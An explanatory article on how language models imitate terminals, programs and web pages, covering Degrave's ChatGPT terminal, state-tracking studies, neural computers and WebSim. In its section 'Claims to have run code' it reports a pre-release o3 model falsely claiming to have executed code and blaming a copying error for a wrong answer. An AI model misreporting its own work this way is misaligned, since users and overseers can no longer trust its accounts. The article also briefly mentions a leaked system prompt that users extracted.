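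The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of code, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) found that such training improved tracking in openly available models too. Code may teach models to track entities because the values of its variables keep changing. But training on code doesn't seem to be essential for easier cases. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used short, natural stories in which people carry objects from place to place. A model with only 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) matched human readers, who were right 75% to 80% of the time. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes.

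These stories had at most four objects in four places, and Drożdż and Heilbron asked where a particular object was, while Kim and Schuster asked what a particular box contained. The first question includes the object's name, as `cat x` includes the file's name. The second is closer to `ls`, whose output left out `x` and `y`.

### Does the model keep a running record?

A model could get these answers by updating an internal record after each operation, as a real computer does. It could also gather the relevant operations from the text only after it reaches the question.

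In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for such a record in small models they had trained to follow shuffles. The input was a sequence of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model had to give the order of the objects after each one. To see how the model did this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current order from its internal activity, a method called probing. They also used patching, in which they replaced part of that activity with activity from another input and checked whether the answer changed.

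Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements into one, then combined the results, and so on. This works because A and B combined, followed by C, give the same result as A followed by B and C combined. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer can double the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 128 steps. Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used a similar method for the rest. There was no sign that the models went through the rearrangements one at a time. Both kinds were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, beyond which their accuracy fell sharply, although the first kind generally did better on longer sequences.

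This type of network can learn to combine many changes, but Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models without such special training use a cruder method. They gave the boxes task to several open models and trained probes on the internal activity of CodeLlama-13B just before it answered. Probes for the contents of the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time on objects the text had mentioned. The model had evidently computed the contents of one box without keeping a record of every box.

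When the text says that someone removes an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed. The mark that affects the answer isn't tied to the box, so the model becomes less likely to name the object whichever box it is asked about. This causes no trouble in the original task, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations and tested each with 300 examples. The percentages show how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

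| Situation | Equivalent with files | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0 when it is in Box 3 | Try to delete a file from the wrong directory | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0 when Box 3 has one too | Delete one of two files with the same name | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach, then put a peach in Box 0 | Delete a file, then create it again | 62% | 1% |

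When the researchers erased the mark from the model's internal activity, the missing object often came back, which supports their explanation. It came back less often in the third situation, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

This weakness is more likely to affect files than the original boxes, since different directories often contain files with the same name. Neal's session had two programs named `z`, and ChatGPT still ran the one in `glik` correctly after he had moved the other. That isn't strong evidence that ChatGPT lacks the weakness, because his `mv` command didn't include the name `z` and `glik/z` had already printed "Ho Ho" several times.

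Silent changes also make training harder. Siems and colleagues trained models on records of Python sessions in which commands swap the values of five variables and occasional `print` commands show some of them. When they fine-tuned a small existing language model on sessions of 64 commands, its accuracy dropped as values were printed less often. A network designed to carry a state forward from step to step learned the task well and kept working on longer sessions. This suggests that logs full of silent changes are poor training material for ordinary language models unless the logs also show the results.

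### Long sessions

The models of late 2026 can read much longer transcripts than ChatGPT could in 2022, but they still fail to track some kinds of change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests four cases, in increasing order of difficulty. In the first, a value never changes after the program sets it, like a file that the user saves and leaves alone. In the second, the program replaces the value, as when the user overwrites a file. In the third, the new value depends on the old one, as when a script keeps adding to a counter in a file. In the fourth, two variables swap values, like two files exchanging names.

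The test covered Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models. All did well on the first two kinds. On counters and swaps, they did no better than guessing once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). In a long terminal session, a model should therefore keep track of files more reliably after many saves and overwrites than after many renames.

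Models can track swaps better if they write out their reasoning. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave ten models five lists of 1,000 room swaps among five people and asked where everyone ended up. Three models, including Claude Opus 5.5, were right on all five lists, and four were right on none. Lee also gave a 27-billion-parameter model sequences of just two rearrangements, and it solved 3 of 100 without visible reasoning and 96 of 100 with it.

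This kind of reasoning takes many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5, another of the three successful models, typically wrote about 27,700 tokens to answer one question about 1,000 swaps. If an imagined terminal discards its reasoning after each reply, it may have to redo much of it for the next command. Systems that store the state outside the model avoid this repetition.

A stored state can also carry one mistake into every later step. Lee tested a system in which a small model read each event and an ordinary program updated the state. In one run of 43,687 events, the model misread event 278, and the state was wrong from then on. A model that rereads the transcript at each step can recover from a mistake if the original commands are still there. This advantage was limited in Neal's session because the transcript also contained the wrong listings.

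Eventually the original commands leave the context window. *Chatbots in a Honeypot World* put the window's limit for the ChatGPT of December 2022 at about 8,000 tokens, or 5,600 words, and suggested that an attacker could use the imitation terminal for hours before the model needed its instructions again. Displaying an important file from time to time keeps a recent copy of its text in the window. Without one, the model can rely only on its general expectations about what a computer contains.

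Those expectations can restore a deleted file as well as lose a new one. Suppose a user creates `plan.txt` and deletes `.bashrc`, a settings file found in most Linux home directories. If both commands have left the context window and nothing later mentions either file, a full listing of the home directory will probably include `.bashrc` and leave out `plan.txt`.

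## How programs seem to run when nothing executes them

When a user displays a saved file, its text is already somewhere in the transcript, but the output of a program usually isn't there yet when the user runs it. A real computer produces the output by carrying out the program's instructions, while an imagined computer has to get from the program's text to its output some other way.

### Four ways to the right output

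A model may produce a program's output from memory instead of computing it. The prime-number program in LangChain's replay of Degrave's session, which also appears in T1T4N's *Python one liner* (2022), looks for primes among the numbers from 2 to 59,048. It divides each number by 2, then 3, and so on, and counts the number as prime if the first division without a remainder is by the number itself. The program tests the whole range before it prints the first ten primes. ChatGPT had to recognize this odd expression as a search for primes, which takes some skill in reading code, but it could then have recalled the ten numbers, since many textbooks and web pages list them. *Running Python inside ChatGPT* describes a similar success with the Fibonacci numbers, which are also widely known.

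Much terminal output is standard wording with a few values filled in. The command `wc` counts the lines, words and characters in a file and prints those three numbers with the file's name. Neal ran it on his file containing "hi there", and ChatGPT printed 1, 2 and 10, followed by the right name. Only the 10 is wrong. It should be 9, because the file has seven letters, a space and an invisible character that ends the line.

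Other output needs only a small change to nearby text. Neal wrote a one-line C program that printed "ho ho". He then passed its source code through `tr h g`, which replaces every h with g, and compiled and ran the result. ChatGPT correctly printed "go go". This answer is easier to produce than the steps of altering, compiling and running a program suggest, because "ho ho" was already in the transcript and a model can change each letter without carrying anything over to the next.

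Decoding base64, a way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols, is also a local task, because every four characters stand for three bytes. Another early user gave ChatGPT an encoded message with deliberate spelling mistakes. ChatGPT decoded it but tried to correct the mistakes, which a real decoder would have left alone. Its output therefore depended partly on what text was likely, as well as on the encoded characters.

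With some programs, a model can hardly get the right output without following the steps. In these programs, each step uses the result of the one before, the final output isn't well known, and a simple change to nearby text won't produce it.

A correct answer doesn't show which of these ways the model used, but a small change to the program can help. If Degrave had replaced `[:10]` with `[-10:]`, the program would have printed the last ten primes in its range instead of the first ten. His laptop would have done the same work, but ChatGPT could hardly have memorized those ten numbers, so its answer would have been much better evidence of whether it could compute them.

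### Ten seconds against thirty

Degrave remarked that ChatGPT took about 10 seconds to list the first ten primes, while his own machine took 30. A laptop running the one-line program above spends nearly all its time on more than 160 million divisions, none of which ChatGPT did. Almost none of those divisions affect the first ten primes.

A larger search would widen the gap, without limit. If the program searched up to 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, instead of 3¹⁰, Degrave's laptop would need more than 1,500 years at the same speed, while ChatGPT could still print the same ten numbers in about 10 seconds.

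The result reverses for a program that does little computation but prints a lot. The command `seq 1 1000000` prints every whole number from one to a million, which takes a laptop well under a second. A language model would have to write nearly seven million characters, one token at a time. Its speed depends on how much text it reads and writes, regardless of how much computation the program would require.

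### What Neal's wrong answers suggest

Neal's session contains many small computations with exactly one right answer. The table leaves out the ones ChatGPT got right, such as listing the numbers from 7 to 12.

| Command | Correct output | ChatGPT's output |
|---|---|---|
| `yes` | y, on line after line without end | An error message |
| 5+7 in base 5 | 22 | 12, then 32 |
| `seq 7 22`, keeping lines that contain a 1 | 10 to 19, and 21 | 11, 17, 21 |
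| `seq 1 22`, keeping lines that contain a 1 | 1, 10 to 19, and 21 | 1, 11, 21 |
| `echo a x b i`, passed to `sort` | a x b i | a, b, i and x on separate lines |
| Count of the names in `/bin` | 56 lines, 56 words | 179 lines, 1,378 words |
| Loop starting at x=6, y=1 | 6, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Loop starting at x=7, y=1 | 7, 5, 4, 3 | 6, 5, 4, 3 |

ChatGPT seems to have used the wrong template when it replied to `yes`. It printed "missing operand" and a suggestion to try `yes --help`, which is how many Linux commands respond when run without a required argument. No reply could have been fully correct, because the real command prints the letter y until someone stops it and a reply has to end. In another early user's session, ChatGPT printed `^C`, which appears when a person interrupts a program and is how recordings of endless commands tend to end.

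ChatGPT answered the base 5 question with 32, which is seventeen in decimal. The correct answer is 22, because twelve is two fives and two ones. ChatGPT's answer still had the right form, with two digits that base 5 allows, and its last digit was correct. The extra 12 was the answer to Neal's previous command, which asked for the same sum in decimal.

In the `seq` commands, Neal used a filter called `grep` to keep only the lines that contain a 1. Every number ChatGPT printed contains a 1, but it left out eight of the eleven correct lines in one case and nine of twelve in the other. It seems to have produced examples of numbers that pass the filter without testing each number in turn. The answer 1, 11, 21 also goes up evenly in tens.

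The `sort` command puts lines in order. Neal gave it only one line, so it should have printed that line unchanged, but ChatGPT sorted the letters instead. The result looks like the output in tutorials, which usually show `sort` with one item per line. It is also what a person who typed this command probably wanted. ChatGPT may also have been producing the result Neal wanted when it let him run his compiled program by typing `a.out`. Most Linux machines would have rejected that, because the shell doesn't look for programs in the current directory unless the user types `./` first.

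ChatGPT's count of the names in `/bin` has the right format, but the numbers are invented. It gave 179 lines and 1,378 words, though it had earlier listed 56 names there. The two numbers should also be equal unless a filename contains a space, because `ls` puts each name on its own line when it passes its output to another program.

The loop requires a model to track two values at once, x and y. Each pass prints x unless y is zero, then subtracts one from both. The loop stops when x reaches 2.

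| x | y | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | nothing |
| 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 |

ChatGPT printed the right number of values, three, and stopped in the right place, but it left out 6 instead of 5. This produced an unbroken countdown, which is much more common in text than a countdown with a gap. ChatGPT made the same mistake when Neal changed the starting value to 7.

Neal also asked for a calendar of 1926. ChatGPT gave every month the right number of days, but March, July, August and December began on the wrong day of the week. For example, February ended on a Sunday and March began on a Tuesday. Each month is valid on its own, but to get the whole year right, the model has to carry the weekday over from one month to the next.

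### Fixed text and gaps

In *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2026) separate the standard wording of terminal output from the values that fill it. They collected 18.7 million Linux command outputs from machines with different users, files and settings. They then grouped outputs that came from the same form of command and reported the same kind of success or failure. In each group, the pieces of text that appeared in every output in the same order form a template, and the text between them goes into gaps.

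One example is a `stat` command that asks for a file's size in the form `size=` followed by a number. The recorded output was `size=128`. The template contains `size=` and the end of the line, so the model only has to write 128. In this case, the user's command already contains the fixed text but not the number, so the model has to get the number from elsewhere or make one up.

Ragsdale and Boppana trained five small models, with about 60 million to 600 million parameters, to write either whole outputs or just the gaps in a template. A separate program chose the template from the command alone, and 94.2% of its choices were compatible with the correct output. They scored each output from 0 to 1 by the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct it, relative to the length of the longer text.

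Templates raised the average score only from 0.789 to 0.808. They helped much more where they covered between half and three quarters of the output, raising the score from 0.742 to 0.879. Even with the best possible template, filling in the gaps remained difficult. Scored on the gaps alone, the models averaged 0.860 on outputs with up to 16 characters to fill in and 0.510 on those with more than 256.

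An output can score well overall and still contain a wrong value. If a terminal printed `size=129` instead of `size=128`, the output would score 0.89, although the size is the only thing the user asked for. Where templates covered more than three quarters of the text but not all of it, the models scored 0.949 on the complete outputs and 0.797 on the parts the templates didn't cover. Someone glancing at a simulated terminal is also likely to overestimate its accuracy, because most of the text on the screen is standard wording.

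The scores also come from favorable conditions. The models had trained on a million records from the same machine that supplied the 1,000 test commands, so they could have learned some of its values. GPT-4o mini, a general chat model given only a description of the machine, scored 0.488. The test treated each command separately, with no effects carried over from earlier ones.

### Why long computations need written steps

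A language model passes its text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. The forum post *LLMs and computation complexity* gives two sentences to complete. One needs only the last word of "the United States of America", while the other needs the result of applying SHA1, which computes a fingerprint of some data, 500 times in a row to "abc123". Each fingerprint is the input for the next, but the model has the same number of layers for each token of this answer as for the word "America".

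William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal stated the limit precisely in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). Their theorem covers transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, under three assumptions. The number of layers does not depend on the input's length. The precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of that length. The network must also answer without writing anything first.

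Under these assumptions, every yes-or-no problem that a transformer can solve belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of *n*. The gates can do simple logic and check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. Such a circuit can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

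Merrill and Sabharwal's version of TC⁰ lies inside L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of working memory proportional to log *n*. L in turn lies inside P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of *n*:

TC⁰ ⊆ L ⊆ P

Running an arbitrary program for *n* steps and reporting the result is one of the hardest problems in P. If a fixed-depth transformer could do this immediately for programs of every size, L and P would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, and if so, no such transformer can exist.

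The theorem is about what happens as inputs grow, so it doesn't rule out any particular short program. Neal's loop runs four times, and a network with dozens of layers could in principle handle it. ChatGPT's mistake there shows a limit of what it had learned. Some long computations also have shortcuts, such as the one Li, Guo and Andreas found in models trained on shuffles. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for 500 rounds of SHA1.

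Writing intermediate steps removes much of the limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a result from the last layer can go back through the first. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps can grow as a power of *n*. If the number grows only with log *n*, the steps add little. The proof covers what transformers could do with the right weights, which training might not find.

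Degrave's prompt demands only the terminal output, so ChatGPT has to answer straight after the command, without writing such steps first. *LLMs and computation complexity* concludes that language models can't solve computationally hard problems because they do a fixed amount of work per token. That would follow only if models always had to answer without writing steps.

The output can sometimes hold the intermediate results the model needs. In a countdown, the model can work out each number from the one printed before it. Neal's loop prints x but never y, so the transcript shows how far the countdown has got, while the model has to work out y again for each line. This fits ChatGPT's mistakes, since the countdown ended correctly but the test on y went wrong.

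Reasoning models can follow Degrave's rules and still compute, because they can work through intermediate steps that the user doesn't see. Lee's model could hardly ever combine two rearrangements without such steps, but almost always could with them. But the time an answer takes then depends again on how much work the task requires.

*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer that runs a program exactly by recording which memory locations each step changes and their new values. To read from memory, the transformer uses one attention layer to find the right address in these records and another to retrieve the value. A step that changes one location takes 2*w* + 4 tokens, where *w* is the number of bits in a stored number, so with 64-bit numbers it takes 132.

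Running the prime-number program this way would take a model more than 20 billion tokens, even with only one step per division. At 100 tokens a second, that would take over six years. A reasoning model would do better to notice, as a person asked to predict the output would, that the first ten primes don't depend on how far the search goes.

### Models that write or carry out the steps

Meta trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), partly on records of Python programs that showed the variables' values as each line ran. Given a new program, the model can predict the same kind of record before it gives the result. If Neal's loop were rewritten in Python, the record would include the step where x is 5 and y is 0, so both values would already be written out when the model reached the test.

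Each line of such a record is still a prediction. If the model writes a wrong value for y, later lines will build on it, just as ChatGPT built on its own wrong directory listings.

Designers can avoid prediction errors by setting a network's weights themselves. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) shows how a network with a fixed number of layers can emulate a simple computer if its output is fed back in as its next input. The input holds both the instructions and the memory. Looping lets the network carry out a sequence of steps too long for a single pass.

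*Loom* (2026) describes a more practical network that runs programs written in a small part of C, which includes whole-number variables, loops, conditions and fixed-size arrays. A compiler turns a program into simple instructions, and the network carries them out. On every program tested, the results matched those from running the same instructions in an ordinary interpreter. The network needs only about 8,000 nonzero weights and can run in a web browser.

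Other projects build this kind of machinery into existing language models. According to *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026), QwenPU and Qwenputer each compile a processor into an open model with about 4 billion parameters, and qwenFS adds a file system. A model with a compiled processor can in principle both talk to a user in ordinary language and execute a program exactly.

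Christos Tzamos and others at Percepta present their own version in *Can LLMs Be Computers*. They begin by noting that models can solve research-level mathematics, but that the same models struggle with long, simple computations, such as multiplying two numbers or solving a small Sudoku, without outside tools. This understates what models can do when they write out their working, as Lee's tests with 1,000 room swaps show. But writing it out is slow, and in the article's subtitle Tzamos and his colleagues promise "exponentially faster inference" for programs that run inside the transformer.

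These systems are closer to a virtual machine than Degrave's terminal was, because they execute the user's program. They would run Neal's loop correctly, but they couldn't invent a file of jokes or a web page. A language model can do that because of the text it was trained on, which is also the source of its tidy countdowns.

### Screens without programs

Some researchers have trained networks to generate images of a computer's screen instead of text. In *NeuralOS*, Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one on recordings of a simple Linux desktop with four applications. The system receives mouse movements, clicks and key presses and draws the next image of the screen. One part of the network updates an internal record of the computer's state, such as which windows are open, and another part draws the image. Unlike ChatGPT, the system therefore has a record of the computer's state that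 is separate from the visible session.

At first, NeuralOS closed windows when the cursor moved towards the close button, even if the user didn't click. Most of the realistic training recordings came from an AI agent that usually went to the button to click it, so the movement was a good predictor of the window closing. The researchers added recordings of random mouse and keyboard activity to break the link.

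NeuralOS also simulated a game that had never been on the recorded machine. Its training data combined footage of the shooter Doom with made-up scenes of someone opening and closing it from the desktop. Once the model was trained, a user could launch the game, walk around, shoot and quit. No game program was running, but the pictures responded to the controls as they had in the training examples. NeuralOS was less precise with the keyboard, which makes it a poor substitute for a terminal.

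In *Neural Computers* (2026), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues at Meta and KAUST, a Saudi university, trained a video generator on recorded terminal sessions, including about 50,000 in which Python did arithmetic. The user gives it an opening image and a prompt describing the session, and it generates a video of the screen. At a practical font size, the text could be sharp but was often wrong. On the more controlled recordings, about 54% of the characters and 31% of the lines were correct after training.

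The researchers tested the model on 100 arithmetic problems that weren't in its training data. It got 4% right. When they changed only the prompts, it got 83% right.

The new prompts probably supplied the answers or something close to them. The researchers warn that such prompts can give hints, or even shift the calculation to a separate text model. About half of their video model's arithmetic training examples had included the correct answer in the description, so the model was well prepared to use this help. They take the improvement as evidence that the model follows its prompt and draws the requested text faithfully, and they don't claim that it learned to calculate.

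Another of their experiments suggests the same thing. The generated video matched the real recording better when the description quoted more of the on-screen text. A video model that can draw "42" in the right place is useful, but something else may have to calculate that number.

Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, got 71% on the same problems. Zhuge and colleagues suggest that Sora 2 might have a stronger underlying model or extra training, or that a language model might solve the problem and rewrite the prompt before it reaches the video generator. They think their result makes the last explanation the most likely. A score for the whole system can't show which explanation is right, because the output looks the same in each case.

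### Claims to have run code

Degrave asked ChatGPT to pretend, but a model can also claim to have run a program when the user wants a real result. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research organization Transluce in April 2025, examined conversations in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had no tool for running code. It often claimed to have used Python anyway. In one case it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer.

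In another conversation, the user asked for a random 512-bit prime. The model gave a number and claimed to have tested it with a program, but the number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying mistake.

A model can easily recall the first ten primes, but a random prime of about 154 digits is unlikely to appear in any text. The model can easily write a number that looks right, since it needs only the right length and an odd last digit other than 5, but only about one in 177 odd numbers of that size is prime. A real program would generate candidates and test them until one passed.

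Transluce found false claims of having run code more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its other chat models. It suggested that one possible cause is that the model can't see its reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asks how it got a number, the model no longer has the reasoning that produced it and has to construct an explanation from the visible conversation. Running a short Python script is a plausible explanation, because a person would normally have got the number that way.

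## Web pages that exist only when requested

When a user runs a program on an imagined computer, the program's text is usually in the transcript, so a model could in principle work out the output by careful reasoning. But a web page comes from someone else's computer. If the user asks for this morning's front page of a newspaper, the transcript contains nothing about the page except its address, so the model cannot work out the headlines by reasoning.

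### Browsing inside the 2022 terminal

To fetch a page, a real computer first looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a number called the IP address. It then connects to the server, the computer at that address, and requests the page. The server sends back the page in HTML, the code that describes a web page's text and layout, or an error such as "404" if it has no such page.

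ChatGPT read the address in Degrave's command and, without fetching anything, wrote the kind of page that usually appears at such an address. Many addresses indicate what is on the page, because they contain the name of the site, a date and several words of the headline. The task was also easier because Degrave used a text-only browser, so ChatGPT didn't have to imitate pictures.

The network's faults were imaginary too. The girlfriend of one early user who could not get online had the same trouble, but she eventually connected by looking up the site's IP address by hand and using it instead of the domain name. This is a sensible fix for a broken DNS on a real machine, but ChatGPT had no DNS. Perhaps it worked because help threads in which someone tries it often end in success. Or perhaps each new attempt gave the model another chance to write a page instead of an error. She could have told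 these explanations apart by repeating the original request just as many times.

### PyTorch 1.12.1

The most puzzling reply from Degrave's network mentioned PyTorch 1.12.1. That version came out in August 2022, but Degrave believed ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021.

The answer was out of date. PyTorch 1.13 had come out in late October, so a terminal with a working connection would have returned 1.13 in December.

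At the end of September 2021, PyTorch was still on version 1.9. Version 1.11 came out in March 2022, according to Exxact's *PyTorch 1.11.0 Now Available* (2022), and PyTorch (2022) announced 1.12 on 28 June. Version 1.12.1 was a small bug fix release, according to its release notes.

ChatGPT might have seen some text from after September 2021, its stated cutoff. *A List of Leaked System Prompts* (Rickard, 2023) reproduces a hidden prompt that users extracted from ChatGPT. It gives a knowledge cutoff of 2021-09, a current date of 1 December 2022, and "Browsing: disabled". A model can make up a prompt when asked for one, but it could hardly have guessed the day's date, so at least that line is probably genuine. The cutoff line affects what ChatGPT says about its knowledge, but it can't remove anything the model has learned.

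The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the same cutoff for most of that model's data, with a footnote saying that both stages of training included a small amount of more recent material. GPT-4 is a later model, but ChatGPT's training data may well have included some newer material too, since OpenAI's trainers were still writing conversations for it in 2022.

ChatGPT knew little about 2022, though. *FreshLLMs* (2023) reports an April 2023 test in which ChatGPT correctly answered 63.1% of questions about matters before 2022 and 7.7% of questions that required later knowledge. Some of the correct answers in the second group may have been guesses. OpenAI had finished training the underlying series of models early in 2022, before version 1.12 or its bug fix existed, so the version number would have had to come from the small amount of text added afterwards.

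ChatGPT could also have extrapolated the version number. *DecodingTrust* (2023) treats events of 2023 as unknown to GPT models but reports that the models could readily infer the answers to certain types of question about them. Version numbers are easier to infer than most events because they rise regularly. In 2020 and 2021, a new PyTorch series came out every three or four months. Someone who knew of no version after 1.9 and saw December 2022 in the prompt might guess 1.13 or 1.14, a little higher than ChatGPT's answer.

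Even a careless guess had a good chance of matching a real release. Eight version numbers from 1.10.0 to 1.13.1 end in 0 or 1, and six of them had been released by the day of the session. Degrave would have found a release date after September 2021 for any of the six. In LangChain's replay, the model gave 1.8.1, which is also a real version but dates from early 2021.

A larger test could separate memory from guessing. Mazur (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff*, asked GPT-4 Turbo 50 times for the death date of each of 168 celebrities who died between January 2022 and the start of August 2023. Death dates suit this test because newspapers report them widely and nobody can extrapolate them. The model was right 92% of the time about deaths in January 2022, 77% about January 2023 and less than half the time about March 2023. It gave no correct dates for deaths from April onwards.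 For one football coach who died in March 2023, it sometimes gave the date and sometimes answered that he was alive.

The same approach would have worked on Degrave's terminal. He could have repeated the request fifty times and then asked which bugs version 1.12.1 had fixed. A model that had only continued the numbering would not have been able to answer correctly. He could also have put a different date in the prompt to see whether the version number rose with it, which would have meant the model was extrapolating.

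*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) later refined such tests by checking a model against successive versions of the same source. This finds the model's effective cutoff for that source without access to the training data. The paper found that effective cutoffs often differ drastically from reported ones and vary between sources. ChatGPT's knowledge of software releases may therefore have ended at a different time from its knowledge of the news.

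A chat model that refuses a question about recent events may still know the answer, because developers train chat models to decline questions about events after a declared cutoff. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), the chat model Grok-4 answers well on events up to late 2024, after which its scores drop and its refusals rise sharply. Degrave's prompt left ChatGPT little room to refuse, which may be why it gave a number.

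OpenAI has since replaced the December 2022 model, so the question will probably stay open. A lucky guess seems the best explanation, because the model had little text from after August 2022 to learn from and many of the plausible guesses were real versions.

### The chatbot at OpenAI's address

Degrave also found a page at ChatGPT's own address that described a large language model named Assistant. In his post on Engraved, he concluded that ChatGPT understood that a model like itself might be found there. He noted that ChatGPT thought its own name was Assistant, and wondered whether it had guessed that it was behind that address.

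ChatGPT had been public for only a few days, so its training data can hardly have included the page. But the address contains the words "chat" and "openai", and the hidden prompt in Rickard's list begins "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI". If ChatGPT was using that prompt, the name and the description were already in its context when Degrave typed his first command. Training had also made it prone to repeat the description, and OpenAI listed the overuse of such phrases among ChatGPT's faults.

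The model still had to infer a connection that the prompt didn't make explicit, between OpenAI's chat page and the assistant in the prompt. When Degrave sent the page a question, the model had to work out that a chatbot would answer it, and then write the answer. Writing it required no knowledge of itself, because ChatGPT could explain artificial intelligence in the imaginary chatbot's reply just as it would have in its own.

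In LangChain's replay, a different OpenAI model, whose prompt also described an assistant, also put a chatbot on its imagined version of OpenAI's site. It was not the model behind the real page, so recognizing itself cannot explain what it wrote. Someone with access to the hidden prompt could change the assistant's name and maker, then request the same page. If the new name appeared there, the model had taken the page's description from its prompt.

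### How WebSim makes a page

WebSim put the imagined internet in a graphical browser. Rob Haisfield and his co-founder started it at a hackathon in spring 2024, inspired by WorldSim. In a demonstration that Latent Space recorded, Haisfield promised that any address would work, with no 404 errors.

The user types an invented address into an address bar on WebSim's site, and WebSim sends it to a language model, which was Claude 3 at first. By the time BGR published *Mind-Blowing AI Instantly Makes Artificial Web Pages From Anything You Type*, users could choose from several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The model writes the page in HTML, with styling code for fonts and colors and often some JavaScript for programs that run inside the page. The user's real browser then displays the result.

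Clicking a link sends the link's address to the model, which writes another page. Users can also add pages to a site by editing its address. Tom's Guide's *Creating a website with Websim AI* describes adding `/deals` to the address of an invented travel site to get a page of travel deals. When a user submits a form, WebSim intercepts it before it reaches a server. *An In-Depth Usage Guide*, a page hosted on WebSim, explains that the form's contents become part of the next request to the model.

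In WebSim, every part of the address works as a prompt. On the real web, an ending such as `?security=unbreakable` passes a value to a program on the server, which normally ignores it unless a programmer has written code to handle it. The guide suggests that in WebSim the same ending might produce a messaging service with unbreakable security. Haisfield added `year=2035` to the address of a company that offers access to language models and got a list of models from the future. He also visited the Wikipedia of a world where octopuses were the intelligent species, and switched between the ordinary page and a version with "secrets revealed" in its address.

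Plain English also works in the address bar. Haisfield preferred addresses because he thought they sometimes made the fiction more immersive for Claude. An address also looks like part of a web page's record rather than a request to an assistant, which may help for the same reason that shell prompts helped WorldSim.

### Real scripts and imaginary servers

In WebSim, the model writes a program and the user's browser runs it, whereas in Degrave's terminal the model wrote the output of programs that never ran. If a WebSim page contained a correct script for finding the last ten primes in Degrave's range, the user's computer would do the divisions and print the right numbers. The model can still make mistakes in the code, but a user can find them by running it.

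Haisfield's audience saw this in a copy of Figma, a tool for designing screens. The first version looked right but did nothing. A user called Neil worked on it until he could draw rectangles, but they kept disappearing. He then told the model in plain English to use a canvas, an area of a web page that scripts can draw on, and to add familiar drawing tools. The finished page looked like a program from 1995. Haisfield drew a picture in it and saved the picture as a file on his own computer, whereas the files in Degrave's terminal never became real files.

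Other pages requested permission from the browser to use the motion sensor, and some users got speech recognition working. Haisfield's own slides were a WebSim page that used reveal.js, a real library for presentations. Claude had recalled the address where browsers can download it. Faithfulness mattered again here, because the browser had to fetch the library from the real web, and the slides would not have worked if the address had been slightly wrong.

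The server behind these pages was still imaginary. Visitors to one demonstration could "log in" to a simulation of Elon Musk's Gmail account and read the messages. A real mail service checks the password and fetches stored messages from a database, whereas the model made up an inbox that Musk might have. BGR's reporter asked for an online shop about the meaning of life and got a brand name and a range of products with prices, but the shop had no stock. A WebSim page can therefore include a calculator as reliable as any other, but a bank balance it displays is made up.

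Early WebSim pages could contain only what a model could write as code. Joscha Bach was fond of a page that imitated sites with AI-generated photographs of cats. Claude couldn't produce a photograph, so it wrote code to draw a square with a face, and it described the result as hyper-realistic. Later versions of WebSim could also generate images.

### Why another visitor gets a different site

WebSim stays consistent in three ways, and they differ in how far anyone can rely on them.

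The model's input includes some of what the user has already visited. WebSim's *Intermediate Guide* explains that browsing history influences new pages, and recommends starting small and building from there. When a user clicks from an invented shop's front page to its product list, the earlier page can supply the shop's name and style. The same mechanism kept Degrave's jokes in their file, and it is no more reliable here, so details can change from page to page.

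WebSim also stores finished pages. A user who returns to a saved page gets the same HTML as before, without the model generating it again, and can share a link to it. WebSim stores only pages that someone has already opened, so the links on a saved page may still lead to pages the model hasn't written yet.

Running code keeps its own state. The rectangles in the repaired Figma stayed where the user had put them because the browser stored their positions. This state normally disappears when the user leaves the page, unless the script saves it or WebSim includes it in the next request.

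The same invented address can produce different pages for different users. Haisfield told his audience that if they typed his Figma address into their own accounts, the model would "make up something entirely new". Their browsing histories differed from his, and the model's output is partly random, so even two users with identical histories could get different sites. On the real web, two visitors see the same page because they reach the same server. To show someone else the same page, WebSim users had to share the link to a saved page, which leads to a real server.

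Bach described these systems as generating much of their state on the spot. After a dramatic change, he argued, the system produces something new and presents it as the result of a transition. His description fits an imagined inbox better than it fits a drawing program whose code is running.

### Later designs

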